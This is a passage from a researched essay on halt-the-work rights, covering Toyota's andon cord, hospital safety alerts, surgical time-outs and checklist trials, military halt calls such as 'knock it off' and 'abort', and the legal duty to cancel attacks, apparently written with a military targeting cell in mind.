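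Either side can break the understanding. Workers can pull the cord to get a rest when nothing is wrong, or never pull it because they fear punishment. Supervisors can punish even a justified pull. Workers can also retaliate by pulling constantly, and managers by taking the cord away. Suspicion on one side can easily create suspicion on the other. If a supervisor thinks a worker is idling and tells her off, her colleagues may conclude that pulling the cord is dangerous and let real defects go down the line.

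GM's workers had reason to distrust the company. In 1984 it said it wanted teams and joint problem solving in its union contract, but a leaked memo then suggested that it planned to use the new contract to cut jobs. A worker who helped fix the cause of a problem might have been helping to eliminate her own job.

The physical design of a stop system can also make it unusable. In 1995 Shook visited a plant near Detroit owned by one of the three big American carmakers. He saw a worker attach the wrong part to a car and realise it only after the car had left his station. The worker had no cord and no team leader nearby. A red button about 30 paces away would have immediately shut down the entire line and brought a supervisor, who would probably have been unfriendly. The worker let the car go on with the wrong part. On paper he had more power to stop the line than a Toyota worker, but he had no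 way to ask for a small amount of help.

Workers at Ford's truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord about twice a week, by the BBC's count, compared with about 2,000 times at Toyota's Kentucky plant. The difference is hard to explain because Ford had prepared carefully. Lean Blog (2007) relays Liker's account that the company worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened. It also created team leaders who were trained in problem solving and had no job on the line, so they were free to answer a pull. The report that Lean Blog quotes attributed the low number of pulls to generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

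The BBC's Toyota figure is doubtful, but the true gap between Toyota and Ford is probably larger. Fewer defects at a brand-new Ford plant are unlikely to explain it. So a cord will fail if nobody answers it, and can fail even if a trained person is waiting to respond.

### The Patient Safety Alert at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, also tried the idea. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* recounts that most employees believed reporting their own errors would get them punished or fired. Incident reports that were filed typically sat on a shelf for months.

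In 2002 the chief executive, Gary Kaplan, took the hospital's executives to Japan for two weeks to study Toyota, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. Cathie Furman, a nurse in the group, watched workers stop the line and fix a fault with their colleagues. She admired this but, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety*, worried that mistakes happen in a hospital every day, so if everybody could stop the work, it might never start again. GM's managers had feared much the same at Fremont, but they thought workers would stop the line out of laziness, while Furman expected staff to report mistakes honestly.

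The hospital went ahead with its Patient Safety Alert System. Any employee can send an alert in person, by phone or through a web form about any object, person or process that could harm a patient. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *How Can Andons Improve Patient Safety?*, senior leaders and safety specialists then look for a fix and a way to prevent the problem from recurring. They try a change, study the result and adjust it.

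The hospital alert goes to people with more power than a Toyota team leader, who can usually free a bolt but can't redesign the seat. A nurse who reports that two drugs have nearly identical labels needs someone who can change how the hospital buys or stores them. But a hospital has no equivalent of the fixed position where Toyota's line stops automatically if a problem hasn't been solved. If the response is slow, ward staff have to hold off themselves until someone deals with the hazard.

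An alert may also concern a colleague, possibly a senior doctor. In the National Academy of Medicine's *The Lean Approach to Health Care*, the hospital's leaders describe new "compacts" that set out what the organisation and its physicians, leaders and board members owed one another. These put at least part of a relational contract in writing. The institute says the hospital also had to learn to blame processes instead of people before employees would trust the system.

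The system was still running more than ten years after its introduction. This suggests Furman's fear of a permanent standstill was wrong, although the account comes from the hospital's own institute. The system's survival doesn't establish that patients were safer, because an alert can help only if somebody notices the hazard in time. In 2004, two years after the trip to Japan, an avoidable error at Virginia Mason killed a patient.

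### Why people stop pulling

Someone asked Ohno how a team leader could have a standard routine for unpredictable events. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) reports his answer, which his former colleague Harada shortened to "When it flashes, go." The leader can follow that rule only if he is free to leave whatever he is doing. Harada warned against giving leaders someone else's job on the line. They should spend the time between calls working on the causes of earlier calls.

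A leader can quickly run out of time to answer calls. Flinchbaugh assigns each leader six to ten workers. If ten workers each pull the cord five times in an eight-hour shift and each call takes a minute, the leader is busy for 50 minutes, so a worker who pulls at a random moment has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding the leader busy. If each call takes five minutes, the leader is busy more than half the time, and most callers have to wait. On a one-minute job cycle, almost any wait means a stopped line or a car that moves on with its fault.

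In *Will a real andon system bring the factory to a full stop?*, Ballé (2017) says that at most of the companies he has seen install an andon system, requests overwhelm the local managers, answers take longer, and the workers give up and stop pulling the cord. From a distance, the drop in calls could look like success.

Ballé also describes an electronics company that avoided the trap. Its machines stopped only after making about ten faulty components in a row. The director in charge of improving production wanted them to stop at every fault, but the maintenance team said this would halt the plant. So the director had the whole team spend a week on just three machines, fixing every cause of stoppages they found. Those machines could soon run at normal speed and still stop at every defect. The team then moved on to the next three, and eventually the company did the same in all its plants.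 Ballé concedes that this is harder with people than with machines, because it is awkward to explain why some workers should get more attention than others.

Even when the response is prompt and the fix lasts, how the leader treats the worker who called also matters. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes Lean Blog, points out that a worker who pulls the cord faces the consequences immediately, because the lamp shows her station's number and a supervisor walks over. If she lets the defect go, somebody else has to deal with it later, and she goes home at the same time either way. Graban thinks the supervisor's first ten seconds at the station largely determine what sort of reputation a worker gets for pulling the cord, and that the real test of the supervisor's response is a false alarm, especially the second in a row from the same worker.

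Graban argues this from experience, without measurements, but it fits the behaviour of the water utility crews and the Richmond refinery workers. He suggests asking whether anyone has used the cord in the past month and what happened to them afterwards. He says a manager who doesn't know should find out first.

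## The surgical time-out

A Toyota worker has to decide to pull the andon cord, but a surgical team holds a time-out before every operation, so nobody needs courage to start one. But a junior nurse who hears the surgeon name the wrong knee during the time-out still needs courage to object.

Hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission, an American body, have had to hold time-outs for two decades, according to the commission's *Right Patient, Right Care*. The World Health Organization (WHO) included the time-out in its Surgical Safety Checklist, launched in 2008. *Implementation of Surgical Safety Checklists in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a review from December 2025, traces the idea of a surgical checklist to industries such as aviation, where crews use checklists before and after a flight.

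### The three pauses

The WHO (2009) checklist divides 19 items among three pauses. In the first, before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and the anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation, its site and her consent. They also check that the surgeon has marked the site on her skin, and ask about allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding. The patient can usually still answer for herself, including about where the pain is.

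The time-out is the second pause, just before the first incision. Everyone in the room, including students, stops and gives their name and role, unless they have already met. A nurse might then ask whether everyone agrees that this is patient X, who is having a hernia repaired on the right side. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, must each say so. The surgeon goes through any unusual steps, the likely length of the operation and the expected blood loss, and the others raise their own concerns. The team also confirms that the patient has had any antibiotics she needs within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

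The last pause comes before the patient leaves the operating room. A nurse confirms aloud the operation performed, the count of sponges and instruments, and the labels on any tissue samples. This check is too late to prevent a wrong incision, but it may reveal a sponge left inside the patient.

One person, often the circulating nurse, runs all three pauses. This coordinator has something close to a right to halt the operation, but only at those pauses. WHO says she "can and should prevent the team from progressing" until it has dealt with each step. It also warns that this may irritate or alienate her colleagues, and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator carefully.

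### When one person disagrees

The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, sets the current American rule for hospitals. A designated member of the team starts the time-out immediately before the procedure. Everyone who will take part from the beginning must join in and agree on at least the patient, the site and the procedure. If a patient is having two procedures and a different person performs the second, the team must hold another time-out.

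If the nurse thinks the operation is on the left knee and the surgeon thinks it is on the right, they have not agreed and should not start. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government health agency, describes this as a "fail-safe" mode, in which the operation does not begin while any member of the team has concerns. A halt right has the same default.

The hospital rule doesn't specify who settles the disagreement, and the time-out has no equivalent of the ultimate work authority on an offshore platform. The surgeon, whom the nurse has just contradicted, is usually the most senior person in the room. The consent form, the mark on the skin and the scans are all within reach, which helps the nurse because the team can check them. A few minutes' delay also rarely harms a patient having a planned operation.

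The time-out works only if the documents are right. Some errors arise days earlier in a doctor's office, an X-ray department or a laboratory, and AHRQ PSNet acknowledges that even an ideal time-out would not catch them all. If a patient needs surgery on the right knee but the clinic wrote "left" on every form, the team can read the forms aloud, agree and still operate on the wrong knee.

WHO also allows exceptions in emergencies. If no relative can confirm an unconscious patient's identity, or the team has no working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, the team may still go ahead if the patient's life or limb depends on it. But WHO wants the team to agree on this first, which makes an override harder than in the offshore system, where it takes only one person.

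The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025), which cover outpatient clinics, acknowledge that these procedures work best where everyone feels empowered to protect patients. A hospital can't order people to feel that way, and what the surgeon says probably matters more than the rule requiring a time-out. The Joint Commission's *Make Time for a Time Out* (2022) describes a physician who used the pause to tell the team to stop the surgery if anyone noticed anything wrong, which in effect gave everyone the right to call a halt at any point in the rest of the operation.

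### Trials of the checklist

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for one group of patients, introduced the checklist in one to four operating rooms at each hospital, and then recorded outcomes for a second group. Complications fell by about a third and deaths by nearly half.

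WHO estimated that using the checklist everywhere could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of the study's publication.

Ontario then provided a much larger test. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Neither deaths nor complications fell significantly. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but are hard to reconcile with the 43% fall in the risk of death found by pooling earlier studies. Among children in Ontario, the complication rate stayed at about 4.1%.

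*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) has the most careful design of the three studies. It reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually gets the treatment but the order is random. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart. If complications had been falling everywhere for some other reason, they should also have fallen in the specialties that had not yet started using it.

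| Study | Where | Cases before and after | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 3,733 and 3,955 | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals in Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals in Norway | 2,212 and 2,263 | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |

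The Norwegian "after" figures cover only operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist. When Haugen and colleagues included the 820 operations where staff skipped some or all of it, complications still fell to 12.4%. Deaths fell significantly at the smaller hospital, from 1.9% to 0.2%, but hardly changed at the larger one.

### Why the results differ

The study by Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group, and surgical results tend to improve over time anyway. The researchers also told each hospital where its practice was deficient, visited it, and had a full-time data collector there, and people often do better work when they know they are being watched. Only two of the eight hospitals had routinely confirmed the patient's identity and the surgical site aloud before the study, so most had much room to improve.

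The poorer hospitals may have gained the most. The death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the sites in low- and middle-income countries, while the fall at the richer sites was not statistically significant. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a November 2025 review, likewise argues that a checklist is especially useful where staff and equipment are short, because it holds every operation to the same basic steps.

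The Ontario study has the same basic weakness, since it also compared results before and after hospitals adopted the checklist. It is less open to selective reporting because it covered nearly every hospital in the province. Six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications afterwards and three had significantly more. If only the six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very successful.

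But Ontario may also have been a poor place to detect a benefit. Nearly 90% of the operations were planned and about 60% were day cases, so few patients were likely to die. Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than following each patient. That may partly explain why their complication rate was so much lower than the Norwegian one.

The Norwegian trial is harder to dismiss, although it randomised only five specialties. Haugen and colleagues did not calculate how similar the patients within each specialty were, so their result is probably less certain than it looks. Orthopaedic operations, which had fewer complications than most other types, also rose from 33% of cases before the checklist to 55% afterwards. Adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the estimated effect.

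Team training is another possible explanation. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the eight-hospital study, large effects had come only from projects that combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering care from before surgery to discharge. Ontario required no formal team training. But 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme, and the Norwegians mainly gave lectures and handed out information, so training can't fully explain why one checklist worked and the other didn't.

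Teams probably differed more in how seriously they used the checklist. In Norway, nurses recorded during each operation whether the team had completed all three parts. Ontario's hospitals reported their own totals, which the province then published.

These trials also don't establish whether a time-out stops the wrong operation, and they provide only indirect evidence about whether a pause makes people catch and stop mistakes. Operations on the wrong patient or body part are far too rare to account for thousands of complications, or for a fall of several percentage points. In the eight hospitals, surgical infections fell significantly, and in Norway both infections and breathing complications roughly halved. If the checklist caused these improvements, it was probably through antibiotics, better preparation and better communication.

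### Compliance on paper and in the room

Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, doubted those figures, as The Hospitalist reported in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Other hospitals have recorded much lower rates. In the Norwegian trial, teams completed all three parts of the checklist in 73% of operations. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of patients. Patients there were much less likely to die if the team had completed the checklist, and somewhat more likely to die if the team had not used it at all. But teams are more likely to skip the checklist when a patient is already dying, and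 Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection explains much of the difference.

Observers in operating rooms have seen similar problems. Participants completed their time-out exchanges in only about half of 200 planned operations. Spot checks elsewhere found errors in 40% to 60% of time-outs. In another set of operations, at least one team member was actively distracted in more than 10% of cases.

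These observers were not in Ontario, so nobody can use their figures to work out how much of the 99% was box-ticking. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. The water utility crews who ticked items they could not possibly meet were doing much the same thing.

Compliance was still poor in studies from 2026. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* reports that teams at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal held a time-out in 67% of emergency operations and confirmed the patient's identity in only 53%. They left the checklist blank in 38%. Teams have the most reason to hurry in an emergency, and mistakes are probably easiest to make then.

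*Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams* surveyed 328 staff at four hospitals in Zhongshan, China. They knew the procedure moderately well but scored lower on carrying it out. Because they reported on their own performance, it may have been worse than their scores suggest.

### Wrong-site surgery

Surgeons still operate on the wrong part of the body. The Joint Commission received 1,575 reports of serious adverse events in 2024, including 127 wrong surgeries. Reports of wrong surgeries rose by 13% from 2023 (Danford, 2025, *Patient falls, wrong surgeries, care delays lead rise in sentinel events*), but reports of all kinds rose by 12%, so hospitals may simply have been reporting more.

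According to *make all surgeries the right ones*, from the American association of operating-room nurses (AORN), about two-thirds of the wrong surgeries were at the wrong site, and in more than half of those the surgeon or anaesthetist worked on the wrong side of the body. The rest involved the wrong patient (12%), the wrong procedure (11%) or the wrong implant (9%). Nobody died, but 36% of the events caused severe permanent harm.

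Nerve blocks and pain injections made up a third of the wrong-side cases. An anaesthetist often gives a block before the surgeon is ready, so a single time-out just before the incision would come too late to prevent an injection in the wrong leg. This is a good reason for the American rule requiring a second time-out when a different person performs the next procedure.

The true number of wrong surgeries is unclear because hospitals report them voluntarily. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 Joint Commission moves* reports that The Joint Commission warns against using the figures to judge how common each type of event is. An older estimate in Healthcare Purchasing News' *The Joint Commission and AORN taking time for time outs* puts wrong-site surgery in the United States at about 40 cases a week, or roughly 2,000 a year. That is 16 times the number of wrong surgeries of all kinds that hospitals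 reported in 2024.

Even an accurate count of wrong-site surgeries would leave out the mistakes that people caught in time, as a record of offshore accidents does. The Joint Commission lists failure to follow safety procedures among the most common causes of wrong-site surgery. If a team never held the time-out, its mistake is little evidence of whether the pause would have worked.

### Planted errors

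Two surgeons at a children's surgery department in Rhineland-Palatinate, Germany, tested this. Over 16 months and 1,800 operations, they deliberately made a false statement in 120 time-outs. They gave the wrong name, side, procedure, age or sex, or said that a child with an allergy had none. The parents had consented to the study, but the rest of the operating team did not know about it. The surgeons kept the errors to fewer than one operation in ten so that nobody would start looking for them.

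They had expected their colleagues to catch more than 90% of the errors, but someone spoke up in only 65 of the 120 cases (54%). The teams completed every element of the time-out in all 120, so an inspector checking only compliance would have given them a perfect score.

Colleagues noticed the wrong sex 77% of the time but the wrong age only 30% of the time. The false ages differed from the real ones by up to 50%, so a ten-year-old might be described as five or fifteen. People seem to have listened closely enough to catch an absurd error but not a plausible wrong number.

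Rank also mattered. Anaesthesiologists caught about 42 of the 65 errors, nurses about 18, surgical trainees four, and medical students one. The anaesthesiologists were senior doctors who did not depend on the surgeon, and they needed the patient's age and allergies for their own work. They also read out their own part of the time-out, which may have kept them alert. The trainees worked directly under the surgeon who was making the mistake.

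This result counts against the idea that having many people watching makes a team safe. If six people had each had the same independent chance of catching an error and speaking up, a team rate of 54% would mean that each did so only about 12% of the time. But the chances were far from equal. The anaesthesiologists alone caught 35% of all the planted errors, so adding more students would have made little difference.

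The study can't separate people who failed to notice an error from those who noticed and kept quiet, because nobody asked them afterwards. The two groups would need different remedies, as they did on the Deepwater Horizon. The surgeons suggested giving everyone in the room something to say during the time-out. This might help with both problems, since a student who has to confirm the patient's age aloud must at least look at it. They doubted that just telling people to pay more attention would achieve much.

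The test took place in one department, and other teams may do better or worse. The teams also had very little time to react, because the ethics committee required the surgeon to correct any error that nobody had caught by the end of his part of the time-out. Somebody might have spoken up a minute later. However, nobody "corrected" a true statement in any of the 120 time-outs. A targeting cell could run a similar test.

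The department also had a written rule that nobody hands over a scalpel until the whole team has agreed, except in an emergency. The rule lets the nurse holding the instruments stop an operation simply by not handing over the scalpel. But the surgeons in the study were making their mistakes on purpose and had no reason to defend them, so nobody on the team had to keep objecting, or hold back the scalpel, while a surgeon insisted that he was right.

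## Halt calls that armed forces already use

In the German study, nobody had to keep objecting while a surgeon insisted he was right. Armed forces already let very junior people stop some dangerous activities with a word, although soldiers and sailors might seem even less likely than nurses to contradict a superior. Most of these halt calls exist to prevent accidents among the forces' own people, and several apply only in training.

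### Ranges, guns and mock air battles

On an American rifle range, anyone who sees something dangerous, such as a soldier walking in front of the targets, may shout "cease fire". Everyone stops shooting immediately, and the officer running the range decides when they may start again.

In air defence, "cease fire" has a narrower effect. The American services' shared code book, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), defines it as an order to stop firing but let missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is the order to stop firing and also destroy the missiles in flight. A halt call needs an exact meaning that everyone has learned, because the wrong word could leave a missile flying towards a friendly aircraft.

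The command "check firing" pauses artillery and naval guns. According to *Check Firing and Cancel Check Firing*, part of a simulator maker's guide to naval gunfire, anyone can give it when a situation looks unsafe, and the ship instantly stops firing. Whoever gave the command must cancel it before the mission can continue.

Under the gunfire rule, the person who called the halt decides when firing resumes, whereas a deckhand who stops an offshore lift doesn't decide when it restarts. The rule prevents an officer from resuming fire just by declaring the problem solved, but it also means everyone waiting to fire knows whom to pressure. If the person who called the halt loses radio contact, the guns might not fire when troops ashore need them. The guide teaches people to use a simulator, so real crews may have other ways to restart.

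Pilots call "knock it off" to end a mock air battle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) lists the safety grounds for making the call: a dangerous situation is developing, an unexpected aircraft has entered the area, the weather is too bad, an aircraft has a serious malfunction, or a pilot has lost track of what is going on. The last ground is unusually broad, because a confused pilot doesn't have to identify any particular danger.

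Every aircraft must then stop manoeuvring, move clear of the others and acknowledge the call in turn, which quickly reveals whether anyone missed it. If the two sides use separate radio frequencies, the controllers must pass the call to everyone. After the pilots have dealt with the problem, they need spoken clearance from the flight lead, the mission commander or the exercise director to resume.

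A pilot can also stop one engagement within a larger exercise by calling "terminate" or rocking the aircraft's wings. Pilots use these signals when safety isn't at stake, for example when someone has strayed over a boundary. By contrast, the only button available to the worker Shook saw near Detroit shut down the entire line.

The Air Force also forbids using "knock it off" as a trick in exercises, where one side may otherwise try to deceive the other over the radio. If pilots had to wonder whether a call was genuine, some would hesitate.

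Anyone, including a student, can call "knock it off" for safety reasons, according to the U.S. Navy's training text *Air Combat Maneuvering*, though students don't normally call it to end a fight that has met its training goals. On larger aircraft, any crew member can call "time out" over a hazard. Kadena Air Base's *Don't be afraid to knock it off* adds that they can also call it in an emergency if they think the aircraft commander hasn't considered their opinion. That rule would have suited the Richmond employee who raised a doubt and then let it go.

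The phrase "knock it off" has spread to work on the ground. The Air Force Safety Center's *Knock it off, knock it off* describes an airman who saw fuel leaking from an engine during start-up, called "knock it off" and stopped the start. The crew replaced the failed part and carried on.

However, the code book marks "knock it off" as "training use only". In a mock battle both sides obey the call, but a pilot who stopped manoeuvring in real combat could be shot down. That risk is a good reason to keep the phrase out of air combat, but a much weaker reason to have no equivalent when a crew is about to bomb an undefended warehouse.

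### Calling off an air strike

The nearest equivalent to a stop-work call is "abort", which ALSSA defines as ending an attack before weapons release. It is part of close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. A trained controller, on the ground or in another aircraft, directs the attack.

The controller usually says "cleared hot" to permit each attack. Sometimes he says "cleared to engage", which lets the crew choose when to fire within limits he has set. Under American close air support doctrine, he can abort the attack in both cases. The crew can also break off if something looks wrong, and after an abort they need a new clearance to attack.

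The controller may be a sergeant, so a relatively junior person can stop an officer's attack during a battle. He may do it because the aircraft is lined up on his own platoon or because he sees children beside the target. But he has this power because of his job, so a private next to him who sees the children first would normally have to tell him and hope he passes it on. The code book doesn't specify who else, if anyone, may call an abort.

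The controller can also say "continue dry", which lets the aircraft fly its attack run but not release a weapon. The controller can then check a concern without stopping the run, much as a team leader at Toyota can look at the bolt while the car keeps moving.

Other codes help people share doubts about an attack. "Bittersweet" is a warning that an attack might hit friendly or neutral forces. "Geneva" identifies an aircraft, ship or position as protected under the Geneva Conventions, and "investigate" is an instruction to check something, such as a target's identity or the likely harm to civilians. All three could get the right information to the crew in a second or two. But none of them is defined as an order to hold fire, so somebody still has to call the abort.

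### Lee Mirecki and the Training Time Out

The U.S. Navy's Training Time Out policy lets any student or instructor stop a dangerous exercise. The policy followed the death of Lee Mirecki, a recruit who tried to stop such an exercise but could not. GAO's *Navy Training* (1989), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, reconstructs what happened.

Mirecki had enlisted for guaranteed training in aviation anti-submarine warfare. The day after he arrived at aircrew school in Pensacola, Florida, the Navy told him he would also have to complete its Rescue Swimmer School. In one drill there, "sharks and daisies", an instructor grabbed students like a panicking swimmer, and they had to escape and then rescue him.

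Mirecki had nearly drowned as a child. On 3 February 1988 he panicked in the drill and asked to leave the course, which the Navy called a "drop on request", or DOR. Staff counselled him and stressed what quitting would do to his career. A flight surgeon found him not physically qualified because he feared being held in the water. He apparently changed his mind about leaving, and a staff member enrolled him in another class despite the surgeon's finding.

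On 2 March he panicked in the same drill. He held on to the edge of the pool and told the instructors that he was tired and dizzy and wanted to quit, but they took him back to the middle. Later he climbed out, wrapped his arms around an equipment rack, and shouted "I quit", "I DOR" and "please don't put me back in the water". Four instructors broke his grip and put him back in. An instructor had the rest of the class turn away and sing "The Star-Spangled Banner". Mirecki eventually went limp, and doctors pronounced him dead that afternoon. They believed that extreme fear, exhaustion and lack of oxygen had disturbed the rhythm of his heart.

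Mirecki had used the right words, but the people who had to act on them were the instructors he was trying to stop, and they had learned to doubt such pleas. Students who withdrew lost their guaranteed training and went to the fleet without a specialty, so some faked medical problems to get a release that didn't count as quitting. A former head of the school said that students often pretended to faint. GAO thought the faking had probably made the staff less sensitive to real emergencies.

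Nobody else at the pool stopped the drill. The safety observer on the deck, a petty officer who maintained the school's equipment, was wearing boots and had no special training in water safety. He testified that he would have notified an instructor if a student had been in trouble. The instructor who had let Mirecki leave the drill in February was on emergency leave, and the officer in charge had gone to his office to take a phone call.

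A court-martial convicted the acting lead instructor of negligent homicide and sentenced him to 90 days' confinement and a reduction in grade. Another court-martial acquitted the officer in charge of dereliction of duty. Eight other people received administrative punishments.

The Navy closed the school at the end of March and reopened it in June without the sharks and daisies drill. Its new policy let students call a time-out whenever they feared for their own safety or someone else's. They could still withdraw from the course by saying "I quit" or "DOR". Separating the two was useful because a frightened student could now stop an exercise without giving up the course.

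GAO welcomed the change but found several weaknesses. In lifesaving drills the silent signal for a time-out was a pinch, which was in the instructors' guide but not the students'. Students now practised on each other, and the guidance didn't tell them whom to signal. The officer who regularly briefed instructors on the policy had no written instruction to do so, and GAO worried that the briefings would stop as memories faded and staff moved on. Students who withdrew still lost their guaranteed training, which GAO called implicitly coercive.

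CNATRA (1999), from the Chief of Naval Air Training, told instructors to watch for signs of panic, fear or extreme exhaustion, so stopping an exercise no longer depended entirely on the student. CNATRA (2000) required staff to brief students on the time-out signals before training began and again before each high-risk exercise.

The U.S. Navy's *Safety Policy and Procedures for Conducting High-Risk Training* (2004) made calling a time-out a duty. Students or instructors who were worried about their safety, or who needed something clarified, "shall call" one. Training had to stop immediately and could resume only when conditions were safe. The definition didn't specify who decided when conditions were safe, so presumably the instructor did, who might be the person the student had just stopped.

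The policy has lasted much longer than GAO feared. Naval Education and Training Command (2024) required instructors on high-risk courses to learn it, and evaluators to visit every such course at least once every 36 months. A later version of the U.S. Navy instruction directed operational commands to include time-out procedures in their risk briefings for high-risk unit training. The Bureau of Medicine and Surgery's *High-Risk Training Policy* (2025) adopted that version for Navy medicine. These documents are good evidence that a large military organisation can keep a right to call a halt in its written policy for decades, but much weaker evidence that frightened students use it.

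### Aircraft carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is the best-known account of a right to halt military operations outside training. It describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers at sea, where crews launch and land jets within a few metres of fuel, weapons and other people, and most of the sailors on deck are very young.

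Researchers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck had the authority to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior, and an obligation to do so in the right circumstances. Danger there develops too fast for a request to go up the chain of command. Officers might later review or criticise the sailor's decision, but they would not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right.

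If a sailor spots a loose tool on a ship's landing area while a jet is approaching, the pilot can fly past and try again. Another approach uses fuel and takes a few minutes, but a tool sucked into an engine could kill someone. The air boss, the officer who runs flight operations from the ship's tower, controls when they resume.

The researchers described this practice but did not count how often sailors used it. Still, it shows that a force under military discipline can let its lowest ranks interrupt the work, contrary to a common objection. A carrier can use the same rule when launching airstrikes against a real enemy. The rule lets a sailor stop a launch because a bomb is hanging loosely from the wing, but it gives him no say over the target.

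### Whom the calls protect

| Call | Setting | Mainly protects | Who may call | Who restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cease fire on a range | Training | People on the range | Anyone | Officer running the range |
| Check firing | Training and combat | Friendly troops, and anyone near the target | Anyone, in naval gunfire | The person who called it |
| Knock it off | Training | Aircrew | Anyone, for safety | Flight lead, mission commander or exercise director |
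| Training Time Out | Training | Students and instructors | Any student or instructor | Nobody named |
| Suspending flight operations | Training and combat | Deck crew and aircrew | Any sailor on deck | Air boss |
| Abort | Training and combat | Friendly troops, aircrew and civilians | Controller or aircrew | Controller, with a new clearance |

The halt calls that the most junior people can make mostly concern accidents to their own side. This is understandable, because everyone on a flight deck can recognise a fire and wants it put out. It is harder to judge whether a distant building is a barracks or a school, and a commander may suspect that the person objecting just dislikes the mission.

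Only "check firing" and "abort" can readily protect civilians during combat. An artillery observer could call "check firing" if a family walked into the area under fire, because the command covers any unsafe situation. But both calls require someone in radio contact who can see the target or is flying towards it. An analyst hundreds of miles away may have better information but no access to the radio frequency.

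### The legal duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the attack can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

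The article requires only that the attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" and doesn't specify who must act, although its preceding paragraph addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In its 1987 commentary on the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interpreted the duty as falling on planners and commanders, and above all on the people carrying out the attack. That makes sense because a pilot may be the first to see a red cross on the roof.

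Britain took a narrower view when it ratified the treaty in 1998. It declared that the duty extends only to people who have both the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On this reading, the analyst who sees food trucks outside the warehouse would not have the duty, because she can't stop the strike. If an armed force gave her the right to call a halt, it would also give her some of that authority, and perhaps the legal duty too. She might then be held responsible for not calling a halt, much as managers at Tosco blamed workers for not using their stop-work authority.

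The treaty doesn't define "apparent" either. The word seems to mean more than unease but less than proof, and it is fairest to judge people on what they knew at the time. Food trucks alone might not be enough, since they could be supplying soldiers. Other parts of the treaty apply before the truth becomes apparent. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is not being used for military purposes. A halt right would cover the time between someone having a doubt and the truth becoming apparent, by stopping the strike while somebody checks.

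A decision to continue a strike can be hard to judge, as a case from the Kosovo war shows. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. According to NATO, a passenger train appeared too late for the crew to divert the first bomb, which hit it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died. A committee reviewing the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal considered the bridge a legitimate military target. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb, but they agreed in 2000 that the prosecutor should not investigate.

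Several states that carry out air strikes are not parties to the treaty. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. They may still be bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law applies a version of the duty to civil wars as well as wars between states. This version is slightly softer, since it requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack.

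The United States has disputed the study's methods. But in 1987 Michael Matheson, a senior State Department lawyer, said that the United States supported the principle of taking all practicable precautions to minimise harm to civilians. Continuing to attack a building after discovering that it was a school would be hard to reconcile with that principle, so the disagreement is probably more about the exact wording than about whether a commander may ignore such a discovery.

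The larger problem for the analyst is that the article provides no procedure. It doesn't specify whom she should call or what she should say. It doesn't require anyone to answer her before the aircraft arrives, or the crew to wait until her doubt is resolved. Each armed force has to work out how a discovery reaches someone with the power to stop the attack, who may be several steps above her in the chain of command.

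## What carries over to a targeting cell and what does not

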